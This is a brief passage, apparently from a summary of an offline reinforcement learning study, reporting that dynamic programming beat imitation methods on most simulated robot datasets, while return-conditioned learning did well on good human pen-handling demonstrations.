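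In their experiments on simulated robots, dynamic programming beat both kinds of imitation on most datasets. Its advantage was largest in mazes where the data came from erratic behaviour. Return-conditioned learning did well when the stored attempts were already good, as with human demonstrations of handling a pen. One of the dynamic programming methods was highly unstable on that dataset.
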